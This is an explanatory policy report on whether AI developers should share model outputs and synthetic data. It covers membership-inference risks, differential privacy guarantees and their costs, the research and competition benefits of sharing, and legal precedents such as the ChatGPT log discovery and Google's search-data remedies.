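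Liu and colleagues also compared the two risks in a GPT-2 model they had further trained on Enron emails. The emails easiest to extract included form messages, standard notices, and some messages with very distinctive wording. The emails most vulnerable to membership inference were those that had become much more predictable to the trained model than to a reference model. The two groups only partly overlapped, so a developer who tested only for membership inference could miss the passages the model was most likely to repeat.

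## Are synthetic datasets safe to publish?

The danger of publishing a synthetic dataset depends mainly on its purpose. A hospital that cannot share its patients' notes may train a generator on them and publish invented notes with similar statistics. The main risk there is to the real patients' privacy. A developer may instead have a chatbot write 100,000 solved programming problems as training material. Publishing those, like publishing other distillation data, mainly helps others train models with the chatbot's ability. If a developer trained a model on its customers' conversations and published the model's imitations of them, the release could both expose the customers and help a competitor train a chatbot.

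Synthetic records can expose a real patient even if none of them copies her record. Suppose a hospital's 1,000 real records include one 97-year-old woman with a rare blood disease. A generator that fits these records closely might give two of its 1,000 synthetic patients the same disease at a similar age. Without her record, it would almost never produce that combination, so someone who knows her age and diagnosis can infer from the synthetic data that she was a patient at the hospital. Patients with common conditions are safer, because removing one of 80 middle-aged men with high blood pressure would hardly change the synthetic data.

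Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, measured how well synthetic versions of census and hospital records hide whether a target's record was in the original data. Their attacker knows the target's record and the type of generator. The attacker trains several generators on similar data, with and without the target, then trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart. The researchers scored each target's protection from 0, where the synthetic file reveals membership as clearly as the original, to 1, where it reveals nothing about membership. Randomly chosen records scored close to 1. Of five unusual hospital records, four averaged below 0.8 under the simplest attack, and one scored below 0.005 with one of the generators.

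The records most at risk changed with the generator and the attack, so a publisher could not identify and delete them in advance. Stadler and colleagues also compared synthetic data with older anonymisation methods, such as grouping values and deleting rare ones. Synthetic data offered no better balance between privacy and usefulness, and its effects were harder to predict.

### Planted records in synthetic text

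Text has no columns to compare, so an attacker needs subtler evidence. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence by planting artificial records, known as canaries, in two collections, one of film-review excerpts and one of news articles. For each test, they prepared 1,000 canaries and gave each an even chance of being included in the training data. Each included canary appeared 12 times. They then fine-tuned an open model, Mistral-7B, by training it further on the collection, and had it write a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

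The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and used the counts to calculate how probable each canary was. It then compared the result with the average from four reference datasets, two made with the canary and two without. If the model had trained on a canary, that canary's word pairs should be slightly more common than expected.

This attack had an AUC (the chance of ranking a member above a non-member) of 0.62 to 0.74, depending on the type of canary. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it identified 4 to 10 per cent of the canaries in the training data. An attacker with the model's logits identified at least 94 per cent in five of the six set-ups. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in training to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. Publishing the text is therefore much safer than giving people access to the model that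 generated it. The test also favoured the attacker, who knew all the private data except which canaries were in it.

The canaries that the model memorised best were strings close to random text. They were easy to detect with access to the model but almost undetectable in the synthetic data, because a model prompted for a film review writes nothing like them. For film reviews, canaries with 30 ordinary words followed by an unusual ending leaked most, with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for wholly artificial canaries. A medical note that opens with stock phrases and continues with a patient's unusual history has a similar form.

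Searching the synthetic data for copied passages would not have revealed the problem. On average, 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences appeared in the data when the model had trained on that canary, compared with 4.1 when it had not.

### Real records that appear only once

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) used genuine records that appeared once, rather than an artificial target such as a canary repeated 12 times. It focused on the most unusual records in four collections: posts about drug side effects, financial news, European legal documents and hospital discharge summaries. When a model had trained on the records without any privacy protection, the best attacks identified 34 to 61 per cent of the unusual training records in the first three collections, at a false-positive rate of up to 5 per cent.

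The hospital summaries seemed safer, as the researchers found 14 per cent of their targets. The figure rose to 28 per cent when they instead targeted patients with rare combinations of illnesses. A publisher who tests only one kind of unusual record could therefore miss another that is more exposed.

Similar private data and access to the generator hardly improved the attacker's results on average, compared with having the file alone. However, Sun and colleagues tried 32 ways of scoring a record and reported the one that worked best, which favours the attacker. An attacker who chose the method in advance did somewhat worse, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79 instead of 0.79 to 0.83.

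As with other membership attacks, a 5 per cent false-positive rate is too high for screening a large population, but a positive result could still support an existing suspicion about one person.

### Why a file can look private and still leak

Publishers often test synthetic data by measuring how closely it resembles the original. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes the most popular test, distance to closest record. The tester measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest training record, and does the same with real records that the generator never used. The synthetic data passes if, judging by the closest 5 per cent, it is no closer to the training records than to the unused ones.

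This test can catch copying, but a membership attack can use small changes across the whole dataset, as the word-pair attack did. *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) cites several studies in which membership inference worked on synthetic data that had passed similarity tests. It also reviews seven commercial synthetic-data tools and credits only one with a quantified guarantee of differential privacy.

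The law may not require a better test. According to Zhao and colleagues, European data-protection authorities don't accept that synthetic data is automatically anonymous and call for case-by-case assessment, but their frameworks rarely require anyone to test the data by trying an attack. A 2024 Utah law treats synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers. Under that standard, a file could count as non-personal even if an attacker could identify half of the unusual people in the original data.

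### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It applies to the process that produces a release, because nobody can tell from a finished file how much a different input would have changed it. Let *M* be a process with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible releases,

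Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. With a small ε, every kind of release is nearly as likely without the record as with it. The term δ allows for a small chance of a worse failure. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, since otherwise a process could occasionally publish someone's record in full and still meet the definition.

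The limit on membership inference follows directly. Any attack amounts to a rule that says "member" for some releases and "not a member" for the rest. Let *S* be the releases for which it says "member". If *D* contains the target, the left-hand probability is the attack's true-positive rate. The probability on the right, for the dataset without the target, is its false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

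Applying the definition to the releases for which the attack says "not a member" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that such limits on false alarms and missed detections are equivalent to the definition itself. With a negligible δ, they allow an attacker to detect at most these shares of members:

| ε | Members detected at 0.1% false positives (%) | Members detected at 5% false positives (%) |
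|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 99.97 | 99.97 |

At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members can detect fewer than three members in 1,000. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows nearly perfect detection, so it is of no practical use. The actual protection may be better. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a single pair of ε and δ is a loose summary of most private training. For a process that adds Gaussian noise once, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a more exact calculation limits detection to about 8 per cent of members at the same false-alarm rate. Publishers therefore give people much more information by reporting the whole curve of possible error rates than by reporting only ε.

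The guarantee also depends on correct software. Stadler and colleagues tested two published programs at ε = 0.1, where every record should have scored at least 0.89 for protection. Two of the five unusual hospital records scored below 0.1. The programs had taken the range of each column, such as the largest hospital bill, from the private data without adding noise. After the researchers fixed this, most records had the promised protection.

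### Is the remaining leakage real?

When Sun and colleagues applied differential privacy to fine-tuning, the AUC of the best attack on unusual records fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. They report that leakage remained above chance at every setting from ε = 4 to ε = 0.5, but some of this apparent leakage may be an artefact of choosing the best of 32 scores in hindsight. For financial news at ε = 0.5, an attack in the audit reportedly found 16 per cent of members at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, although the differential privacy guarantee allows at most 8.2 per cent. Even if replacing a record counts as two changes, the limit is 13.6 per cent. Each setting had only about 50 trials with the target present, so 16 per cent means about eight detections. Either the software was faulty or, as seems more likely, the estimate was too high.

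The same caution applies to the finding that a tenth of the records carried about 40 per cent of the remaining leakage. If the scores were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the top tenth would hold about 44 per cent of the sum of the positive scores. The records at the top would also change from one release to the next, as they did in the audit. The experiment clearly shows that differential privacy removed most of the leakage, but it is weaker evidence about who remains exposed.

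### Ways to write private text

Private fine-tuning protects the records while the model learns from them. In ordinary training, each example changes the model's weights. Private training caps the size of each example's change, adds the changes together and mixes in enough random noise to hide any one of them. The trained model can then write any amount of text without weakening the privacy guarantee, because nothing done to a private result afterwards can make it less private. Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* that text made this way was about as useful as text from a model trained without privacy.

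Private selection produces synthetic data without training a model on the private records. In Aug-PE, the method from *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024), a model first generates a varied pool of texts without access to the private data. Each private record then counts as one vote for the synthetic text whose embedding is closest to its own. The publisher adds noise to the vote counts, keeps texts with many votes and has the model generate variations on them. After several rounds, the pool resembles the private collection. Each record contributes only one vote per round, so the noise can hide its influence. The publisher can use a commercial model through its API, but must keep the private embeddings secret.

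A newer method, EPSVec, calculates the average difference between a model's internal states for private texts and for its own imitations of them. It adds noise to that average and uses the result to steer the model's writing. *EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier trained only on synthetic film reviews made at ε = 5 was 86.9 per cent accurate at telling positive real reviews from negative ones, compared with 90.7 per cent for a classifier trained on real reviews.

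### The cost in quality

Film reviews are an easy case, since language models have read a great many of them. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SynBench*, tested private generators on nine specialist collections from medicine, finance and law. For posts about drug side effects, a classifier trained on real posts scored 78.6 out of 100, and always guessing the most common label scored 41.8. Classifiers trained on synthetic posts, all written by models with a billion parameters, scored as follows:

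| Method | No privacy | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.8 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 36.4 |
| Selection (Aug-PE) | 63.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 42.2 |
| Steering (EPSVec) | 42.7 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 35.6 |

The synthetic posts from private fine-tuning were less useful than a constant guess, even at the weakest privacy setting. Selection worked much better at ε = 4 and ε = 1. The ranking of the methods depended on the data, and the losses were sometimes moderate. For one collection of hospital summaries, fine-tuning scored 70.7 without privacy and 63.5 at ε = 4, compared with 76.3 for real data. For a collection of asylum cases, no private method did significantly better than guessing.

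Scores on a classification task can also hide poor writing. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) describes text from privacy-preserving methods as often repetitive or incoherent. Such data might still be useful to researchers who only want to sort posts into categories, but probably not to those studying how patients describe their symptoms.

Even the better scores may overstate how well the methods work on private data. *SynBench* found that 9.5 per cent of the posts about drug side effects also appeared in a large public web collection, so the generator may already have been trained on some of them. Across the benchmark, datasets with more overlap tended to produce better synthetic data. A hospital's unpublished notes would have little overlap, and they are the kind of data for which a private substitute would be most valuable.

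### What the guarantee leaves out

A privacy guarantee for each document gives weaker protection to a person who contributed many documents. If ε = 0.5 for each document, a customer with 16 documents has a combined limit of ε = 8, which by the formula above is almost no protection against someone trying to find out whether that customer's data was used. The developer can prevent this by treating everything from one customer as a single record, but must then add more noise or use less of each customer's text. Even treating each customer as one record does not fully protect a secret that many people mention. If 20 employees discuss a colleague's illness with a chatbot, the guarantee for each employee still allows the model to learn what their conversations have in common.

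The guarantee also doesn't cover text the generator was trained on before it received the private records. A model fine-tuned privately on hospital notes can still reproduce a stranger's web page from its original training data. Training the model privately from the start would cover both stages. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained this way, which was less capable than models trained without privacy protection.

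Differential privacy does not prevent distillation. It hides details specific to one record but preserves patterns shared by thousands of records, including skills such as debugging code. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Flemings and Annavaram that deliberately uses differentially private synthetic text to distil models. A developer could publish 100,000 solved programming problems with a very small ε for its customers' data and still give a competitor nearly all of the problems' training value.

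## What does the public gain from sharing?

The benefits of a release should be measured the same way as its risks, by comparing what people could do with it to what they can already do without it. By that standard, publishing some derivatives would achieve very little. For example, if an embedding model is already on sale, publishing a few million of its embeddings of public text would save each user less than $100 in fees. Outputs and synthetic datasets offer more, but each benefit depends on releasing a particular kind of material.

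### What outside researchers lack

Researchers mostly study commercial models as ordinary customers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), which the Mozilla Foundation supported, compared how six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, treated researchers. Researchers could send prompts and often fine-tune a model, but they usually could not get the base model or examine the filters around it. Those filters can distort an experiment. For example, OpenAI's Dall-E and Google's Gemini added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse, so anyone testing the image generators for bias was also testing the added words.

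Researchers also risked losing their accounts. Safety testers try to make a model misbehave, which looks the same as an attack to the developer. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, closed the accounts of researchers who were checking whether it copied protected work, without refunding them.

Released derivatives would fill some of these gaps:

| What researchers lacked in 2024 | What released derivatives could add |
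|---|---|
| Stable model versions, so that others can repeat an experiment | A permanent record of old answers, but no way to ask that version anything new |
| Base models and filters | Samples of the base model's text, or answers from before and after filtering, if the rule required them |
| Training data | The synthetic part only |
| Data on how people use chatbots | Real conversations |
| Protection from suspension and lawsuits | Freedom to study the file without an account |
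| A view of the model's internal workings | Almost nothing |

Sharing real conversations would fill the largest gap, since none of the six developers shared any information on usage trends in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published statistics on how people use their chatbots, but the companies chose what to count. Harrington and Vermeulen do not ask for public logs, however, noting that users expect their chats to stay private. They favour strict privacy controls, access for vetted researchers and schemes in which users donate their own conversations.

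### Findings that needed open data

Outsiders have been able to make some important findings only because the data was public. Harrington and Vermeulen cite audits of LAION-5B, a public collection of image links and captions that developers used to train image generators. The auditors found racist material and child sexual abuse images. However, the same release had given links to this material to everyone who downloaded the dataset. LAION-5B consists of material from the web, so the audits are better evidence for opening training data than for opening model derivatives.

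*Tracing the Roots* (2026) provides closer evidence, because models wrote much of the material in several of the datasets it covers. It tracks test questions as they pass from one published training dataset to the next. Skywork-OR1-RL-Data contained 4,265 of the 4,406 questions in a test (96.8 per cent), and Open-Platypus contained 564 of 799 questions. Questions from TheoremQA, a test of university-level mathematics and science, reached WebInstruct-CFT through three other datasets, so the makers of WebInstruct-CFT may not have known the questions were there.

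A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a test unaided, and training has taught it the answers to 70.6 per cent of the questions, the share in Open-Platypus. It will get those right along with 40 per cent of the rest, for a score of about 82 per cent. Customers and regulators rely on such scores, but outsiders cannot check a closed model's training data for test answers.

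Published conversations and token probabilities have also been useful. Finlayson and colleagues showed that complete logits can reveal an unannounced change of model. Mireshghallah and colleagues could measure how much personal information people give chatbots only because the WildChat conversations were public, but their findings are a good reason not to publish other companies' logs.

The publishers of WildChat and of the datasets in *Tracing the Roots* all shared them voluntarily. These datasets show how useful open data can be, but a company that publishes only because it must may choose less revealing material.

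### What small developers already use

Small developers depend heavily on text from stronger models, whether or not the terms of service allow it. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (May 2026), Nathan Lambert writes that most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini. This is an informed judgement rather than a count, and Lambert has an interest because he helped build the open Olmo models. He reports that Olmo was trained on output from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were trained largely on output from Chinese open ones. Larger companies distill too. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

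*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit of public datasets, found that synthetic sources were growing fastest and came mainly from OpenAI models. The White House accepts that small developers need distillation. Michael Kratsios, whose April memorandum condemned Chinese distillation campaigns, wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

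The datasets have grown quickly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* gives the approximate sizes of three well-known ones, from which the last column follows:

| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

The number of prompts rose 23-fold and the number of tokens a thousandfold, largely because the newest set contains long reasoning traces. A mandate covering only ordinary answers would therefore leave out the material small developers now value most.

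A Portuguese-language project shows both the need for shared data and an alternative to a mandate. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that its team spent four months using 16 graphics processors to make synthetic textbooks, tutorials, stories and legal summaries, filling gaps where Portuguese web text was scarce or poor. That is about 46,000 processor-hours if the processors ran continuously. A suitable public dataset would have saved much of that work, but the team managed without one by running a model on its own machines. A release of mostly English conversations would not have helped the team much.

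A mandate could give small developers new data and permission to train on it, both of which are harder for them to get. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets rework older ones or distil a stronger model, and that truly new data is scarce. Developers' terms generally forbid using their models' outputs to build competing models, but Lambert writes that companies have largely not enforced this. A university whose lawyers take the terms seriously is therefore at a disadvantage to a startup that ignores them. A public dataset with a permissive licence would remove that disadvantage.

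### Why free data may not produce strong rivals

Data is only part of what a competitor needs. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation, or copying another model's answers, is mainly useful early in refining a model, especially when the model enters a new field. A typical dataset has about a million prompts with good answers, and getting the prompts is often the hardest part. The developer must then filter the data, generate more and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less.

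He also reports that the Olmo team, like the OpenThoughts team, found it very hard to get better results from the strongest teacher models. If that holds generally, outputs from the most capable closed model would help small developers less than its test scores suggest, and open models might already be good enough. This weakens the case for requiring release and some of the fears about it.

Lack of computing power is a larger obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A public dataset would not narrow that gap and might make it matter more. Vincent, a computer scientist who writes about the economics of data, warns that open sharing may favour private companies with more computing power over non-profits and public AI projects. If a university can afford one training run on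 a released dataset and a large company can afford fifty, the company is much more likely to find out which parts of the dataset are worth using.

The company may gain less access, since it could probably have collected similar answers through paid accounts. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. A release would probably help small developers make specialised models, such as one for Portuguese legal text, more than it would help them challenge the market leaders.

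### Do developers owe the commons anything?

Some supporters of sharing care more about fairness than about practical uses. AI companies trained their models on encyclopedia articles, forum answers and open-source code that people had written for anyone to use, and now charge for the results. Downes (2025) discusses an article's argument that anyone who benefits from the commons and can give something back should do so. Creative Commons holds a similar view, and the copyleft proposals would make this moral obligation a legal condition.

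Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on open learning, rejects the argument even though he shares his own work freely. When he shares something, he does not mean to create an obligation. He argues that giving on condition of getting something back is exchange, which has different ethics and turns a commons into a marketplace. He adds that the commons is still there after a company has trained on it.

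The first point is persuasive for people who gave their work away without conditions. It does not cover programmers who chose a copyleft licence because they wanted something in return, or authors whose books were among the pirated copies in the *Bartz* case. The second point is partly a prediction and may be wrong. The existing text remains, but a commons also needs people to keep adding to it. Vincent lists several threats to these contributions: chatbots draw readers away from the sites they learned from, automated crawlers burden those sites' servers, and volunteers may become discouraged if private companies profit from their work. He calls the damping effect on contributions arguable and does not measure it.

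If companies do owe a debt, releasing model derivatives is an odd way to repay it. A million chatbot conversations would not bring readers back to Wikipedia or pay for its servers. Only people able to train models could use them, and most of those people did not write the encyclopedia. Money would reach contributors' institutions more directly. *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning and AI as public infrastructure*, from the European think tank Open Future, presents a proposal for a levy on commercial AI systems to fund public infrastructure and the knowledge commons. Open Future has also asked the EU to make dominant companies give others access to their training data.

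Vincent prefers clear rules under which creators bargain collectively for payment, and he thinks AI companies could profit from them. In his hypothetical example, a laboratory is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model distilled from its own. New rules stop the copying but require the laboratory to pay $2 billion to past authors and $1 billion for new data, leaving it $2 billion better off. This bargain works only if the laboratory can keep others from training on its outputs, so requiring it to publish them would undermine the bargain. People concerned about fairness may therefore have to choose between making AI companies pay for the work they used and making them share their outputs.

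### From disclosure to change

Publishing information does not by itself make companies behave better. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, and finds that the required disclosures often cannot achieve the laws' stated goals. A writer who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs to be able to ask about that book and get a yes or no, which none of the current laws it examines provides. An auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs the whole dataset or a large random sample, not just a general description.

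The paper is about training data, but the mismatch is at least as serious for model derivatives. The author would learn almost nothing about her book from a million answers on other subjects. Before choosing what developers must publish, legislators would need to decide which question they want the public to be able to answer.

Enforcement is also difficult, even for something as simple as a food label. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels. A regulator could easily confirm that a developer had published a file, but would find it much harder to show that the file was a fair sample of the model's outputs, or the complete synthetic dataset the developer had used.

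Companies can also comply in ways that defeat a rule's purpose. After American law required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. This left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. A developer under a sharing mandate could similarly publish a huge file of trivial exchanges, or of answers generated just to meet the requirement.

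Honest disclosure can also be expensive. Shen and colleagues note that describing training data truthfully may expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims, while the likely penalty for ignoring California's law is at most $2,500 per violation. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals 600,000 such penalties. Developers have the same incentive to withhold outputs, since a published answer that contains a long copied passage is evidence for a lawsuit.

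A duty to publish might also lead developers to produce or keep fewer model derivatives. A company could delete conversation logs sooner, or generate training examples as needed and discard them afterwards. There is no direct evidence that mandates have this effect, but developers did withdraw token probabilities from their services after the attacks of 2024. Deleting logs might benefit users' privacy, though it would leave auditors with less to examine after something went wrong.

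The effect on investment is less certain. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that training a model, unlike writing most open-source software, requires large spending on hardware and energy. If the claims about distillation are right, he writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Compulsory release would make such free riding easier and could reduce the return on that spending. Yet the leading companies kept investing heavily while much of the industry was distilling their models, so a limited release seems unlikely to stop them. It could still discourage smaller firms whose main asset is a specialised dataset that they paid to generate with a model.

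### Which benefits need release to everyone?

Ordinary consumers would rarely read a released dataset. Shen and colleagues expect disclosures to work mainly through journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them, which raises the question of whether access for those groups alone would be enough.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar position in 2024. Its *Recommendations* say that the government should encourage audits of certain closed models, require them where it has the authority, and aim to give independent researchers access. NTIA considered this especially important for closed models that are ahead of the best open ones, because they show what open models may soon be able to do. It did not recommend that developers publish their outputs.

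NTIA also proposed that the government restrict open models only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. That standard protects developers who want to publish, but it does not settle whether the government should force unwilling developers to do so.

One argument for opening material to everyone is that developers have granted access selectively. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' access programmes let them favour research that suits their own priorities or does not threaten their business. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Anthropic donated model access to an American public research programme, but not for research on model safety. An independent body could choose researchers more fairly, as Harrington and Vermeulen recommend, but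 it would still have to judge in advance whose questions were worth asking. People can use a public file to pursue questions that no committee would have approved.

Public files also make results easier to check. If researchers report that 15 per cent of a set of published conversations contain medical advice, a sceptical reader can recount them using a different definition. Under vetted access, the reader must first get approval, and the developer or the body in charge may have withdrawn the data by then. A company might also give approved researchers something different from what the public gets. Harrington and Vermeulen report that in social media research, data that outsiders collected was more accurate and up to date than data from companies' own research services. For the same reason, they recommend testing a deployed model through its ordinary public service.

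These advantages matter more for some benefits than for others:

| Benefit | Material it needs | Would it survive access for vetted researchers only? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how people use chatbots | Real conversations | Mostly |
| Finding test questions in training data | Complete synthetic datasets | Within one developer's data, yes; tracing them across many developers would be harder |
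| Detecting an unannounced change of model | Token probabilities or rankings, collected repeatedly | Yes, if researchers could publish warnings |
| Letting anyone repeat a study | The exact file behind the study | Only for other approved researchers |
| Helping small developers train models | Prompts, answers and reasoning traces | No, unless they could keep the data and sell what they built |
| Giving something back to the commons | Anything that people may freely reuse | No |

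Public release is least necessary for research on how people use AI models, which also poses the greatest risk to users' privacy. It is most necessary for competition, because a developer must be able to copy the data, train on it and distribute the resulting model. The prompts and reasoning traces that would most help a small company are also the best material for distilling a model's more dangerous abilities, so limiting access to them would reduce both the benefit and the risk.

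## How could a sharing rule keep the benefits and limit the harm?

Courts and regulators have already compelled large technology companies to share chatbot logs and search data. Each of the orders and laws below limits who may receive the data, and none requires public release. They are useful precedents for a sharing mandate, partly because some companies complied in ways that left the data almost useless.

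### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million, according to a court memorandum by OpenAI (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill says the logs run from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise customers' chats.

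OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI argued that producing the rest would invade the privacy of millions of people uninvolved in the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample anyway, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Both judges accepted that conversations containing no copied text were relevant, because they might support OpenAI's fair-use defence.

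National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied the judges. The sample of chat logs was a tiny part of the tens of billions OpenAI keeps, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the logs. If the same sample were released publicly, no protective order would apply, and privacy would depend mainly on the removal of identifying details, which often fails to stop a language model with web search from identifying people.

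Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles.

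In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. They said it had misrepresented its ability to search its logs and training data for their work (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

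### Search data for Google's rivals

Sharing records of what people search for and click on involves the same conflict between privacy and competition as sharing model derivatives. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, US District Judge Amit Mehta ordered it in September 2025 to share parts of its search index and some user data with "qualified competitors". The remedies last six years and leave out advertising data (Fortune, 2025). To qualify, a company must show that it will use the data to compete with Google in search or AI, according to Mondaq. A technical committee will set the privacy protections. Google (2025) asked the court to stop recipients from selling the data or passing it on.

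Google appealed in January 2026 and offered to comply in the meantime with all of the judgment except the requirements to hand over data and supply rivals with its search results and ads. It argued that it could never recover a disclosed trade secret, even if it won the appeal, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). In May, Mehta refused to pause the order because sharing was still months away. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes his ruling that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference for the harms". The Justice Department and Google have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

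The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, also requires Google to share search data with rivals. Google began selling a dataset in March 2024, but few rivals bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, and that it included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, said this filter removed more than 99 per cent of distinct queries, and small search engines most need help with rare queries.

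In July 2026, the European Commission replaced those terms. Rivals will get daily records with more precise locations for five years instead of three, at a price based on Google's costs. They must accept contracts and outside audits. AI chatbots that search the web can also qualify, according to *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026). Sharing is due to begin in January 2027, but The News International (2026) reports that Google has challenged the decision and asked an EU court to suspend it.

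DuckDuckGo welcomed the new method but sees a gap in enforcement. Its policy manager points out that rivals must undergo audits, while Google reports its own costs and filters without one (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo stands to gain from the data, but the objection is reasonable because those costs and filters determine what rivals pay and what data they get.

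### Access for approved researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National regulators vet each applicant. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but must propose another way to provide suitable data.

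The same article lets qualifying researchers study public material on a platform with less vetting. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of research. The duty to give researchers access does not apply to AI developers as such, but a similar law for chatbots could copy its procedure.

### Legal limits on compulsory publication

Compulsory publication could amount to taking a company's trade secrets without paying for them, which the US Constitution forbids. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. A developer could make a similar claim for hidden reasoning traces or an unpublished synthetic dataset, but its claim would be weaker for ordinary answers, which it already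 shows to customers. Open Future argues that trade secrets should not be an excuse for withholding information about training data.

European privacy law may rule out public release where it would allow limited access. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to everyone. An earlier version had limited access to people with a legitimate interest, and the court found that the wider access was not strictly necessary. Chatbot conversations are usually far more intimate than ownership records. Developers required to publish them would probably have to anonymize them so well that even someone with a capable AI model and plenty of time could not identify anyone.

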